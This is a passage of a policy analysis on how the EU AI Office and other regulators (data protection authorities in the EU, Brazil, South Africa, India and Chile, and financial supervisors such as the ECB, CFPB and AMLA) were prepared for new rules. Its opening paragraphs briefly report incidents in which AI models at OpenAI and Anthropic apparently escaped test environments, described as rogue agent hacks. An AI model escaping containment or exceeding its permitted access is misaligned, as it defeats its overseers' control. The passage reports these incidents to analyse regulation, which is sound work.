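On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Office does not appear to have ordered changes to any model or fined anyone.

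The Commission may also lack the legal basis to punish these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and both happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. In Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A year of dialogue with providers had not settled whether the Act applies, and more staff would not settle it either, so the EU's courts may have to.

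### Did the year prepare the Office or leave it dependent on companies?

The speed of the first requests suggests that the preparation helped. If the Office had gained its powers in August 2025, it would have had fewer staff and no procedural rules for evaluations, and it would probably have struggled to question more than 30 companies within a month. Mätzler, who has seen the requests from the providers' side, says the Office "has done its homework".

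However, asking for documents is the Office's easiest power to use. Evaluating an advanced model takes scarce expertise and computing power, and a fine has to survive a challenge in court. The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act is a rough guide to a normal pace. Duties on the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. If the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic open this winter, the AI Office will have moved at a similar speed with a smaller staff.

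Critics say the Office depended on voluntary disclosure during the year, citing the July incident. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) says Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). If the officials are right, Benifei was wrong about how the Commission found out, but the news still came from the companies.

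The incident is weak evidence about the effects of the grace period. Outsiders can rarely see what happens in a company's internal tests, and the power to demand documents helps a regulator only if it knows what to ask for. If the same thing had happened in September 2026, the Office would still have needed OpenAI, the victim or a whistleblower to tell it. It could then have fined OpenAI for concealing a serious incident, if the duty to report covers models in testing.

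The missing training summaries are better evidence for the critics. The Office knew that large providers were withholding documents the law required, and it could do little except complain. Legislators could have avoided this by letting the Office demand information and fine providers that ignored its requests from August 2025, while delaying fines for other breaches until 2026. The Office would have needed some of its procedural rules earlier, but the rules for requesting documents are much simpler than those for inspecting a model.

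Even with its full powers, the Office has to accept much of what companies tell it without checking. In an open letter in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results. On this view, the Office depends on companies mainly because it is short of technical capacity, and the grace period only made that dependence worse for a year.

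### How does one central authority compare with 27 national systems?

The AI Office was ready to start on the planned day, though most member states still lacked at least one of their authorities just weeks before. This was partly because the Office faced fewer obstacles. It belongs to the Commission, which already had offices, lawyers and experience of investigating large technology companies. No national parliament had to pass a law to create it, and no government had to choose between rival ministries or agencies.

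This comparison supports only the conclusion that the EU can get one authority inside an existing institution ready more reliably than it can get 27 governments to prepare theirs. It does not show that a central authority enforces better. Because the high-risk duties were postponed, national authorities have not yet had to enforce them and have no record to compare. Their task is also different. The AI Office questioned a few dozen model providers, while national authorities will have to oversee employers, banks, schools and many small software companies, often in the local language. A central office that did well with model providers might do badly with these organisations.

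Centralisation also concentrates the risk of failure. If the AI Office is overstretched or hesitates, no one else can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, whereas a staff shortage at one national authority does not stop the others from acting in their own countries. Political pressure could also deter the Office from enforcing the rules. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine on Google, and most of the best-known model providers are American.

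The two levels also depend on each other. National authorities enforce the bans and transparency duties for most AI systems outside the Office's remit. The Commission acknowledges that effective enforcement depends on governments naming and funding these authorities properly. Christoph expects central enforcement to avoid the fragmentation that slowed the EU's data protection law, which relies on national authorities with very different resources.

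## What do data protection laws show about starting with or without a regulator?

Data protection laws have a longer record than the AI Act, and countries have timed their regulators differently. The EU relied on existing authorities. South Africa and India chose to create a regulator before the main duties applied, Brazil let the duties start first, and Chile originally planned to start both on the same day. Creating a regulator early in law did little by itself, because politicians in Brazil, South Africa and Chile took months or years to appoint people to run them. The EU's experienced authorities avoided this delay but fell behind because their work grew faster than their staff.

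For the four national laws, the table dates enactment from the president's signature. It counts the gap between enactment and enforcement in whole months.

| Law | Enactment | Regulator working | Duties apply | Penalties possible | First fine | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU (GDPR) | April 2016 | Already existed in most states | May 2018 | May 2018 | 2018 | 25 months |
| Brazil | August 2018 | November 2020 | September 2020 | August 2021 | July 2023 | 36 months |
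| South Africa | November 2013 | December 2016 | July 2020 | July 2021 | July 2023 | 92 months |
| India | August 2023 | Created November 2025, still being set up in May 2026 | May 2027 | May 2027 | None yet | 45 months |
| Chile | November 2024 | No board as of November 2026 | October 2027, under the delay Congress approved | October 2027 | None yet | 35 months |

### Why did experienced authorities struggle with the GDPR?

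The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a 1995 directive that had already required every member state to have a data protection authority. In the two years before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, states adapted their national laws and companies prepared to comply. The authorities could impose fines from the first day. Portugal's authority fined a hospital €400,000 in 2018, and France's fined Google €50 million in January 2019.

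This was the smoothest start of the five, but many of the authorities were short of money before it began. In research published in 2014 by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, most of the authorities covered said they were underfunded and understaffed. They could not afford highly qualified specialists or up-to-date technology for collecting evidence, which limited their ability to monitor organisations and punish violations.

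The GDPR then gave regulators much more work. Companies had to report data breaches to them, people learned they had new rights and complained when companies ignored those rights, and the possible fines became large enough for companies to contest in court.

Governments increased funding for data protection authorities. In its 2020 review of the GDPR, the European Commission reported that the authorities' combined staff grew by 42% and their combined budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019. *DPAs on the ground* explains that the Commission asked each authority for its staff numbers and budgets from 2016 through 2020, a period that includes years before and after the GDPR began to apply.

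In Ireland, complaints grew faster than the regulator's staff. The Irish authority supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in the country. It received about 2,600 complaints in 2017 and about 7,200 in 2019, while its staff grew from about 85 to about 140, so complaints per employee rose from roughly 31 to 51. Complaints are a crude measure of workload, since one may take an afternoon and another may lead to a two-year investigation of a multinational, but the authority had more of both kinds.

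In 2020 Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, complained to the Commission that all 27 member states had failed to give their data protection authorities enough money and staff, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*. The GDPR requires states to provide these resources, as Article 70 of the AI Act does for AI authorities. Brave competes with Google and so had an interest in stricter enforcement, but the authorities had been reporting the same problem since at least 2014.

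Cross-border cases caused further delay. If someone in Austria complains about a company based in Ireland, the Austrian authority passes the case to the Irish one, which investigates and drafts a decision. Authorities in other affected countries can object to the draft, and if the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of an EDPB overview, the authorities' average time to decide a case ranged from 2 to 26 months, and cross-border cases generally took longer. Courts upheld most of the decisions that were appealed, so the authorities' decisions seem to have been mostly sound.

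More staff would have shortened the queues, but investigations also dragged on because the GDPR set no overall time limit for cross-border cases. In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that gives authorities 15 months for most of these cases and 12 months for simple ones, and lets them extend the most complex by up to a year. The limits apply from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR itself began to apply.

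Public reports did at least document the shortages at GDPR authorities. The EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) followed similar overviews in 2019, 2020 and 2021, two of them requested by a European Parliament committee. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish equivalent reports, so a shortage of AI inspectors could last longer before anyone outside government can prove it.

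### Brazil's duties began before its authority had directors

Brazil's president signed the country's data protection law in August 2018 but vetoed the articles that created a regulator, on the grounds that Congress had no power to create one. He created the authority by decree that December, so the dispute delayed it by about four months.

The next delay was much longer, with the authority having no directors for 22 months after the decree. Meanwhile the government tried to postpone the duties, but the Senate refused, and they began to apply in September 2020. The directors took office that November, so companies spent the first weeks under the new law with nobody in charge of interpreting it. Almost none of the first two years had gone into building the authority.

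Congress had separately postponed penalties until August 2021, which gave companies a grace period of more than ten months and the new directors about nine months to prepare. But the directors did not issue the rules for calculating fines until February 2023, so the authority could not use fines, its most important penalty, for the first 18 months that it had penalty powers. It imposed its first fine, on a small telemarketing company, in July 2023.

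### South Africa's long preparation is hard to compare with Brazil's short one

South Africa's president signed the Protection of Personal Information Act in November 2013, and the sections creating the Information Regulator took effect in April 2014. Its members took office only in December 2016. They then had three and a half years before the main duties applied in July 2020, and another year before the grace period ended.

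Finding members for the Regulator took about three of the seven and a half years before the law was enforced. The last year gave companies time to prepare. The three and a half years in between are harder to classify. The Regulator published its main regulations in December 2018, so it spent at least part of that period preparing. But the Act let the president choose when the duties would start, and a government can put off such a decision for reasons unrelated to the regulator's readiness.

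South Africa's regulator had been in office for more than four and a half years when it gained the power to penalise, while Brazil's had been in office for nine months. Both imposed their first fine in July 2023, about two years after gaining that power. This comparison does not show that South Africa's extra preparation achieved nothing.

South Africa's Regulator normally orders an organisation to correct a breach and fines it if it ignores the order, so a late first fine could mean that organisations were obeying orders. The first fine, of 5 million rand, went to the Department of Justice, which had failed to comply with such an order after a cyberattack. Brazil's authority can fine an organisation for the original breach, but its first fine came late mostly because it had to write rules for calculating the amount.

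The time a regulator had to prepare is also a poor measure of how much it prepared. A regulator with ten employees for four years may be less ready than one with a hundred employees for one year. The pandemic disrupted South Africa near the end of its preparation and Brazil while it was still setting up its authority. A better comparison would use each regulator's staff, budget and written procedures on the day it could first impose penalties, and the share of complaints it resolved after that.

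### India created its board first and will give it powers later

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law in August 2023 but let the government decide when each part would start. The government published draft rules in January 2025 and final rules in November 2025. The day it published the final rules, it issued three notifications that created the Data Protection Board, set its size at four members and fixed a three-stage timetable, according to Economic Laws Practice's *Shaping India's Data Protection Regime* (2025).

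The first stage began at once and covered the Board's creation, the Act's definitions and the government's power to make rules. The second, a year later, covers consent managers, services people can use to give, track and withdraw consent to the use of their data. The third starts the main duties 18 months after the rules, on 14 May 2027 according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies DPDP Rules, enforcement timelines and formation of the Board*. Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India’s Data Protection Regime* (2025) counts the 18 months from a day earlier.

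The regulator formally comes before the duties, but Mondaq also lists the Board's powers and functions among the provisions that start in May 2027. Until then, the Board can hire and prepare but cannot investigate companies over the main duties. The duties and the power to enforce them begin together, so companies get no grace period afterwards.

The plan therefore depends on how soon the Board has members. *Cabinet Secretary to head Search panel for India's new data protection board* (Bose, 2025) says that a committee led by the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, selects candidates for chairperson. The government later began the appointments and prepared the Board's computer systems, according to *Government starts appointments process and prepares digital infrastructure*, a newsletter from the privacy consultancy Tsaaro. In May 2026 PAI, an online tracker of regulators,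 still described the Board as "ramping up" and listed no decisions from it. It gave the Board's budget for 2026–27 as 100 million rupees, a little over $1 million, up from 20 million the year before. The tracker is not an official source, but if its figure is roughly right, the Board has very little money to oversee data protection in a country of more than 1.4 billion people.

The May 2027 date does not change if members are appointed late, so any time spent choosing them leaves the Board with less of the 18 months to prepare. Members who took office in January 2027 would have four months to hire investigators and write procedures. The consent manager stage starts earlier, in November 2026. These services must register with the Board, so it needs people who can assess their applications from that date.

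The government has continued to prepare companies for the Act through its technology programme, Digital India, which listed workshops in Hyderabad and Kolkata for late November 2026. This suggests the government still plans to start the duties in May 2027, though the workshops would be just as useful if the duties started later.

The government took almost 17 of the 45 months between enactment and enforcement to publish draft rules. Consultation and revision took another ten, and the transition takes the last 18. The consultation was useful because companies cannot prepare for rules until they are written. The first 17 months are harder to justify. They included a general election, and the Act did not require the government to finish sooner.

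### Chile ran out of time to appoint its agency's board

Chile is the clearest example of how a schedule can leave a regulator no time to prepare. Its data protection law, published in the official gazette (Diario Oficial, 2024), set a start date of 1 December 2026, two years after publication. The new agency's three board members were to be appointed in the last 60 days before that date and could take office only once the law was in force. They then had 90 days to propose the agency's statutes.

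So for 22 of the 24 months, the law did not provide for choosing the agency's leaders. On its first day, the agency would have had the power to investigate and fine companies but no internal rules. It would have had at most six months to finish each infringement case, after which the complainant could go to court. The GDPR's lack of time limits let cases drag on, but a strict limit could have overwhelmed a new agency with few staff. The law did ease the start for smaller companies by letting the agency give them a written warning instead of a fine during the first year.

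The government began preparing without waiting for the agency. In June 2025 it set up an advisory commission to help implement the law, starting with a general assessment, according to the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Primer informe Comisión de Implementación* (2025). The commission could advise a ministry but could not issue binding instructions to companies, which is the agency's job.

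In February 2026, a new Chilean law required the agency to be set up earlier, six months before the duties began, according to a timeline in Advantage Austria's *Ley 21.719 Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). That made the deadline the end of May. On 20 May, the Senate rejected the president's three nominees to the agency's board, according to *Proposal for board members of the Personal Data Protection Agency is rejected*, an alert from EU SEE, a project that monitors conditions for civil society. By early August, two lists of candidates had failed and the government had not publicly presented a third, Captain Compliance's *Chile's Data Protection Reform* (2026) reports.

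On 1 September the government asked Congress to postpone the law by a year. It argued that the agency had to be in place and able to guide companies before the duties began, and that companies needed time to adapt, according to the law firm Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026). The bill would also let the agency give any organisation, not only smaller companies, a written warning during the first 12 months.

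On 26 October, a Senate committee voted to shorten the delay to Chile's data protection law by 47 days, moving the start date to 15 October 2027 (Rijo (2026), *Chile's data protection law faces delay to October 15, 2027*). Congress approved that date in mid-November, partly because the agency was still not set up, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). On 19 November, 12 days before the original start date, El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that the bill was ready to become law. As in the EU that summer, companies learned only at the last moment which date they had to meet.

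Marcelo Drago, who heads Chile's association of data protection professionals, blamed the delay on the state's lack of preparation. In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), Drago argued that the government should have quickly sent the Senate new names and that any delay should have lasted six months at most. Drago added that companies that had prepared on time would have to keep paying for systems the law did not yet require, while those that had done nothing would benefit. The association's members advise companies on the law and have an interest in an early start, but Drago is right that delay weakens the incentive to prepare on time, and the same applies to the EU's postponement.

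Felipe Harboe, a former senator, suggested to the committee that the law could start in stages and that its substantive rules could stay in force, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). This approach would have suited Chile better than the EU, where AI companies were waiting for technical standards that did not exist. Chile's law closely follows the GDPR, so its companies could draw on eight years of European guidance and decisions while they waited for their own agency. Only the agency could settle some questions about Chilean law, but probably few of those questions justified postponing every duty.

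The delay since May 2026 was therefore almost entirely political. The earlier months are a mixed case, because the advisory commission was working while the law prevented the agency from forming. A column in El Mostrador, *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argues that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the state uses them to appoint the board, set up the agency and publish its guidance on time.

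### Who can hold up a regulator's appointment?

Chile's rules make deadlock likely. The president proposes all the first board members together, and two-thirds of serving senators must approve them, so just over a third can block the whole list. If the Senate does not vote in time, the nominees take office anyway, but this does not prevent deadlock when the Senate rejects the list, as it did in May.

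The government's bill kept the two-thirds rule and enlarged the board from three members to five. Rijo explains that on a three-member board, one absence leaves two people to make every decision, and a second stops the board from acting at all. Chile's Congress made the same change when it created the country's financial markets regulator. Five members should make the agency more resilient once it is running, though the effect on appointments is less certain. Parties may find it easier to strike a deal with five seats to share, but they also have more names to object to.

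The bill also required the first appointments at least 12 months before the law starts. This was only just achievable for a start in December 2027. For a start in October 2027, the deadline would have been 15 October 2026, 11 days before the committee voted. Congress approved early appointments of some kind, but the agency's board can no longer be in place for a full year before the duties begin.

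In Brazil, the Senate also had to approve the directors, but it did so within days of receiving their names in October 2020. The president had caused the delay by not nominating anyone sooner. In India, senior civil servants and the government select the members without a vote in parliament, yet the Board was still being set up six months after its creation. A government that chooses the members alone can appoint them quickly if it wants to, but it may also choose people who are reluctant to act against ministries. FRA considers an authority's independence fundamental to objective decisions, and data protection authorities often have to investigate the state, as in South Africa, where the first fine went to a government department.

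## How have financial regulators been prepared for new rules?

New financial regulators have often started on time because they took over work that older regulators were already doing. The US consumer finance bureau and the European Central Bank (ECB) each had working powers about a year after enactment, much sooner than the data protection authorities in Brazil, South Africa, India and Chile. New duties on firms have started on time less consistently. The EU's securities-market rules started a year late. One US auditing duty never started for small companies, because the markets regulator postponed it six times and Congress then exempted them.

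The table counts the gap in whole months from the date of each law.

| Case | Enactment | Original start | Actual start | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US consumer finance bureau takes up its powers | July 2010 | July 2011 | July 2011 | 12 months |
| ECB supervises the largest euro-area banks | October 2013 | November 2014 | November 2014 | 12 months |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority supervises firms directly | May 2024 | January 2028 | Not yet | 43 months, if on time |
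| EU securities-market rules (MiFID II) | May 2014 | January 2017 | January 2018 | 43 months |
| US auditor reports on small companies' controls | July 2002 | Financial years ending from April 2005 | Never | None |

### Taking over powers that older regulators already used

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. President Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010. According to the CFPB history page *September 2010*, Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner announced less than two months later that the consumer protection work of seven federal agencies would move to the bureau on 21 July 2011.

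The older agencies kept enforcing consumer law until the transfer, so borrowers did not lose protection while the bureau hired its staff. Delaying a transfer date therefore does less harm than delaying an ordinary application date. The Act allowed the transfer to take place up to 18 months after enactment, and the bureau could have used the extra time, if needed, with little harm to consumers.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began supervising banks with more than $10 billion in assets in July 2011 and other financial companies, such as payday lenders, in January 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Actions Taken by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2012). Supervising the other companies was a new power, which the bureau could not use without a director. Senators had blocked a vote on Richard Cordray's nomination, and President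 Obama appointed him that January without their approval. Chile's data protection agency met the same obstacle, but the American bureau had inherited powers it could use in the meantime.

The CFPB took its first public enforcement action on 18 July 2012. It ordered Capital One, a large bank, to refund about $140 million to nearly two million customers and pay a $25 million penalty, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB's first public enforcement action hits Capital One for $165 million*. Call centres working for the bank had pressured or misled customers into buying extra products with their credit cards. The CFPB found that some had signed customers up without their consent.

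Cordray said in *Prepared Remarks by Richard Cordray on CFPB Enforcement Action* (2012) that the CFPB's own examiners found the problem during routine supervision. The bureau worked on the case with an older bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It therefore had access to the bank's records and an experienced partner. It announced its first penalty a year after gaining its powers, while the data protection authorities in Brazil and South Africa each took about two years.

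### Examining the banks before supervising them

Until 2014 each euro-area country supervised its own banks. An EU regulation of October 2013 made the ECB responsible for supervising the largest ones from 4 November 2014. The ECB spent the year in between on a "comprehensive assessment" of 130 banks, which held about 82% of the area's bank assets. It worked with 26 national supervisors, and the ECB's *Assessment of 130 euro area banks in 2014* reports that about 6,000 people took part.

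Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB's in-depth review shows banks need to take further action* (2014) describes the two parts of the assessment. An asset quality review checked whether each bank had correctly valued its loans and other assets at the end of 2013. A stress test then estimated how much capital (the funds that absorb losses) each bank would have left under two economic scenarios.

Suppose a bank values a €10 million loan to a hotel owner at the full amount. A reviewer checks whether the owner is still paying and what the hotel would sell for, and concludes that the bank will recover only €7 million. The stress test then starts from the lower figure. According to the ECB, using the review's results in the stress test was new, and it meant that a bank could not pass just because its accounts overstated its assets.

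The ECB published the results nine days before it took over. Twenty-five banks, nine of them in Italy, were short of capital by a total of €25 billion, according to Mondaq's *ECB comprehensive assessment results announced*. The ECB also found €136 billion of doubtful loans and similar assets that banks had not classified as such, according to its summary on beSpacific.

This work prepared regulators in several ways. National officials and ECB staff spent a year applying one method to the same files, which gave them experience of working together before joint supervision began. The templates they filled in gave the ECB comparable data on every bank. The results came with recommendations for each supervisor to follow up, so the ECB knew on its first day as supervisor which banks to worry about and why. The ECB said the exercise had given it "substantial information on the banks" it was about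 to supervise.

The ECB kept less of this capacity than the figure of 6,000 people suggests, because most of them worked for national supervisors or outside firms and many moved on to other work when the assessment ended. Finding bad loans also does not prove that the ECB went on to supervise well. But the exercise itself led banks to raise capital, and 12 of the 25 with a shortfall had raised enough to cover it by the time the results came out.

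The ECB could prepare this way because the regulation let it demand information from banks and national supervisors from November 2013, a year before it could supervise any bank. The EU's AI Office also had a one-year grace period, but it had to rely on what model providers chose to share. The ECB's experience is good evidence that a regulator should be able to demand information while it prepares, even if its other powers come later.

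### Three and a half years to build one authority

The EU's newest financial supervisor, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), has a much longer schedule. The Commission proposed it in 2021, after a major scandal exposed weak defences against illicit money. The EU established it by law in May 2024, and it began work in Frankfurt in July 2025. The new EU rulebook on money laundering applies from July 2027, and national authorities will enforce it alone for the first six months. From January 2028, AMLA will directly supervise 40 banks and other financial firms, while national authorities continue to supervise the rest.

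AMLA met its 2025 hiring target, reaching 120 of a planned 432 staff, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Europe's anti-money laundering body set to be fully operational in 2028* (2026). To fill the remaining 312 posts by January 2028, it has to hire 13 people a month for two years. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, hired about 11 a month when it prepared for online safety regulation. AMLA's target is achievable but leaves little room for a slow year for hiring.

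AMLA also has to decide which firms to supervise. It planned to finish its method for measuring firms' risk in 2026 and make its first selection in 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA issues Single Programming Document for 2026-2028*. AMLA's chair, Bruna Szego, told the European Parliament that the critical steps would have to run in parallel over those two years (Szego, 2025, *ECON LIBE Parliamentary Hearing*). In June 2026 a senior AMLA official said the selection had "already" started (*AMLA 'Already' Shortlisting Institutions for Direct Supervision*, 2026). The official probably meant the preparatory work, but AMLA seems to be on schedule either way.

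Szego has since said that AMLA will assign 200 people to the 40 firms and set up joint teams with national authorities in 2027, according to *AMLA to deploy 200 supervisors for direct oversight, Szego says* (Boffa). That is five people per firm, while the AI Office's safety and compliance teams had about two for each company that the Office questioned in August 2026. The comparison is rough because a bank with millions of customers may need more supervisors than a model provider does, but the AI Office's work is hardly simpler.

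In the *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026), AMLA's executive director wrote that it had moved in 2025 "from a legislative concept to an operational authority". AMLA has leaders, offices and a growing staff, but it has not yet supervised a firm, so its example shows only that a long schedule can stay on course for its first two years. The drawback is that more than six years will pass between the Commission's proposal and direct supervision. This delay is less of a problem in finance than it would be in a new field, because national authorities already check firms for money laundering.

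### A year's delay for data systems

MiFID II is a package of EU rules on trading in shares, bonds and other financial instruments. Legislators adopted it in May 2014 and set it to apply from 3 January 2017. Some of its rules depend on data from the whole market. For instance, how much a trader must disclose about a bond depends on how often people trade it across all exchanges. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) therefore had to collect data from about 300 trading venues on about 15 million instruments, according to EUbusiness (2016).

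Firms could not finish their systems until they had the detailed technical rules. Carbon Pulse reported that ESMA's chair, Steven Maijoor, told the European Parliament that those rules would not be final until mid-2016. That would have left about six months to build and test the systems. Companies waiting for the AI Act's technical standards later faced the same problem.

ESMA warned the Commission in October 2015 that neither authorities nor firms would be ready and that a delay was unavoidable, according to the law firm Orrick. The Commission proposed a one-year delay the following February. The delay became law in June 2016, six months before the rules were originally due to start, which gave firms far more notice than companies later had when the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules.

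The Commission kept working on the detailed rules for MiFID II during the one-year delay. The new start date did not change the timetable for adopting them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes one year delay to MiFID II*. Jonathan Hill, the commissioner for financial services, said that people would get another year to "make the necessary changes to their systems". Firms could therefore expect the rules in much the same form and had little reason to stop work.

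The delay to MiFID II and MiFIR covered the whole package, not only the parts that needed the new data (Deloitte, *EU Commission proposes delay to MiFID II and MiFIR implementation*, 2016). Investors waited an extra year for protections unrelated to trading data, such as a ban on independent advisers keeping commissions from the companies whose products they recommend.

MiFID II started on 3 January 2018. Too many venues had sent incomplete data, so ESMA had to postpone its first figures on "dark pools", where traders hide their orders from the market, until March. The rules still applied during the delay, and the authorities could enforce them.

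### Six postponements and then an exemption

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls. These are checks that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve any large payment. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine and report on the managers' assessment.

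Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending from November 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, gave companies more time if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. The SEC approved the first extension in February 2004, and Law Journal Newsletters' *One More Year* (2005) reported the next. The SEC gave further extensions in two later notices (SEC, 2006; SEC, 2008).

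| SEC decision | Small companies need an auditor's report for financial years ending from |
| --- | --- |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 |

The SEC's main reason for the delays was that small companies would find it harder and more expensive to comply. When it granted the last extension in 2009, it also cited its concern that many small companies had not prepared because they were waiting for a study of the costs. The SEC had already moved the date five times, which gave them good reason to wait.

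Many people expected the sixth extension to be the last, according to Securities Law Blog. The Accountant reported that auditors, who would have earned fees from the reports, hoped the deadline would arrive before the Senate debated an exemption. But Congress exempted small companies from section 404(b) before any of them had to file a report. It did so in the Dodd-Frank Act, which also created the consumer finance bureau. Pillsbury's *Dodd-Frank Act Exempts Non-Accelerated Filers* explains that the exemption was permanent and took effect at once. Managers of small companies still have to assess their own controls.

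The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites an April 2011 staff study, which found that audit fees rose steeply when section 404 began but that compliance costs fell significantly after a simpler auditing standard and new guidance. The staff did not recommend narrowing the duty further. However, Congress had asked about companies larger than the ones it had exempted, so the study does not show that the smallest companies could have afforded the reports. In 2020, the SEC concluded that the costs weigh disproportionately on small companies because much of the expense is the same whatever a company's size.

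Congress extended the exemption to many newly listed companies in 2012, and the SEC extended it to companies with low revenue in 2020. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require an auditor's report only from companies with at least $2 billion of shares held by outside investors. About 19% of reporting companies would still need one, though they account for most of the market's value.

### Why did one delay end and the other become permanent?

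The EU was waiting for ESMA to finish its technical rules and for trading venues to build systems for sending data, and anyone could check whether they had done so. The SEC was waiting for the duty to become cheaper for small American companies, but nobody had said how cheap it had to be.

The delays also differed in who wanted the rules to start. MiFID II's delay applied to the whole market, including large banks and exchanges that had already spent money on new systems and wanted a firm date. In the US, large companies were already complying, so they gained little from making small ones comply too. Congress could exempt small companies and keep most of the benefit for investors. In 2024, companies in the SEC's small category made up 52% of reporting companies but only 1.2% of the total value of shares held by outside investors. That category is wider now than it was in 2010.

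Repeated delays probably mattered as well. After one delay, companies may believe the new date if work continues in the meantime. After several, the sensible choice for a company with little money is to do nothing, and its lack of preparation then becomes an argument for the next delay.

A postponement can help a regulator find out that a duty costs more than it is worth, and Congress may have been right to drop this one for the smallest companies. But no small company ever had to comply, so the SEC could compare costs and benefits only for larger ones. Congress would have learned more from a trial with a sample of small companies than it did from six years of extensions.

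Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules resembles each in some ways. As with MiFID II, the EU set fixed new dates, and writing the missing standards is a task with a clear end point. As with section 404(b), the official justification included costs to companies, and companies that doubt the new dates have a reason not to prepare. If the EU postpones the rules again after the standards are finished, an exemption for some companies will look much more likely.

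### What finance has that AI oversight often lacks

Financial regulators know which firms they supervise. A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, so its supervisor has its name, owners and accounts before it opens, and can later threaten to withdraw the licence. The ECB could list its 130 banks a year before it began supervising them. By contrast, a company can build AI software that ranks job applicants without permission, and an authority may first hear of it from a rejected applicant. Ofcom faced a similar problem with online services.

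Established supervisors can also keep enforcing existing law while a new supervisor prepares, then hand over files and experienced staff. The consumer finance bureau took over work from seven agencies, the ECB relied on 26 national supervisors, and AMLA will form joint teams with national authorities. AI authorities can borrow staff from data protection or product safety regulators, but few of those staff have tested an AI system.

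Banks send their supervisors figures on capital, loans and losses several times a year in standard formats, so supervisors can compare banks and notice changes. Supervisors also have agreed measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its risks, which made the ECB's stress test possible. AI regulators have no equivalent, and even the standard on accuracy for high-risk AI does not specify how accurate a system has to be. Financial regulators can lack data too, as they did under MiFID II, but ESMA knew which 300 venues had to supply it.

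The fourth advantage is funding from fees. The ECB charges the banks it supervises an annual fee, and AMLA will charge financial firms too, so their income can grow with their work. The AI Office, by contrast, has to wait for the EU budget before it can add posts. But a regulator that depends on an industry's fees may hesitate to shrink that industry. A new authority also needs other funding before it has anyone to charge, as Ofcom did.

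These differences are smaller for general-purpose AI models than for high-risk systems. The AI Office deals with a few dozen providers, and those with the most advanced models have to notify the Commission about them. With enough staff, it could plausibly examine every major provider by one method, as the ECB does with banks. National authorities that will oversee thousands of employers, schools and software companies are much less like bank supervisors. Financial regulators also took decades to build their licensing and reporting systems, often after a crisis, so legislators setting the timetable for an AI law cannot simply assume that such systems exist.

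### How the US consumer bureau lost capacity after 2025

A regulator can lose capacity faster than it built it. In February 2025, new leaders installed by the Trump administration at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered staff to stop work. Staff halted 274 examinations of financial companies and 80 investigations, according to *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the bureau's internal watchdog, the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. In April the acting director sent dismissal notices to about 1,400 of the 1,623 employees. The plan would have cut the supervision division from 453 people and the enforcement division from 243 to 50 each, but a federal court blocked it the day after the notices went out.

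The bureau shrank anyway, as 575 employees left voluntarily or reached the end of their terms between January 2025 and January 2026. Replacing them at the pace Ofcom hired for online safety would take more than four years.

The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so Congress does not vote on it each year. This was meant to make the funding hard to cut, but Congress can still change the formula by law. In July 2025, it lowered the bureau's maximum funding from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses. A levy on industry would have had the same weakness if Congress could cap it.

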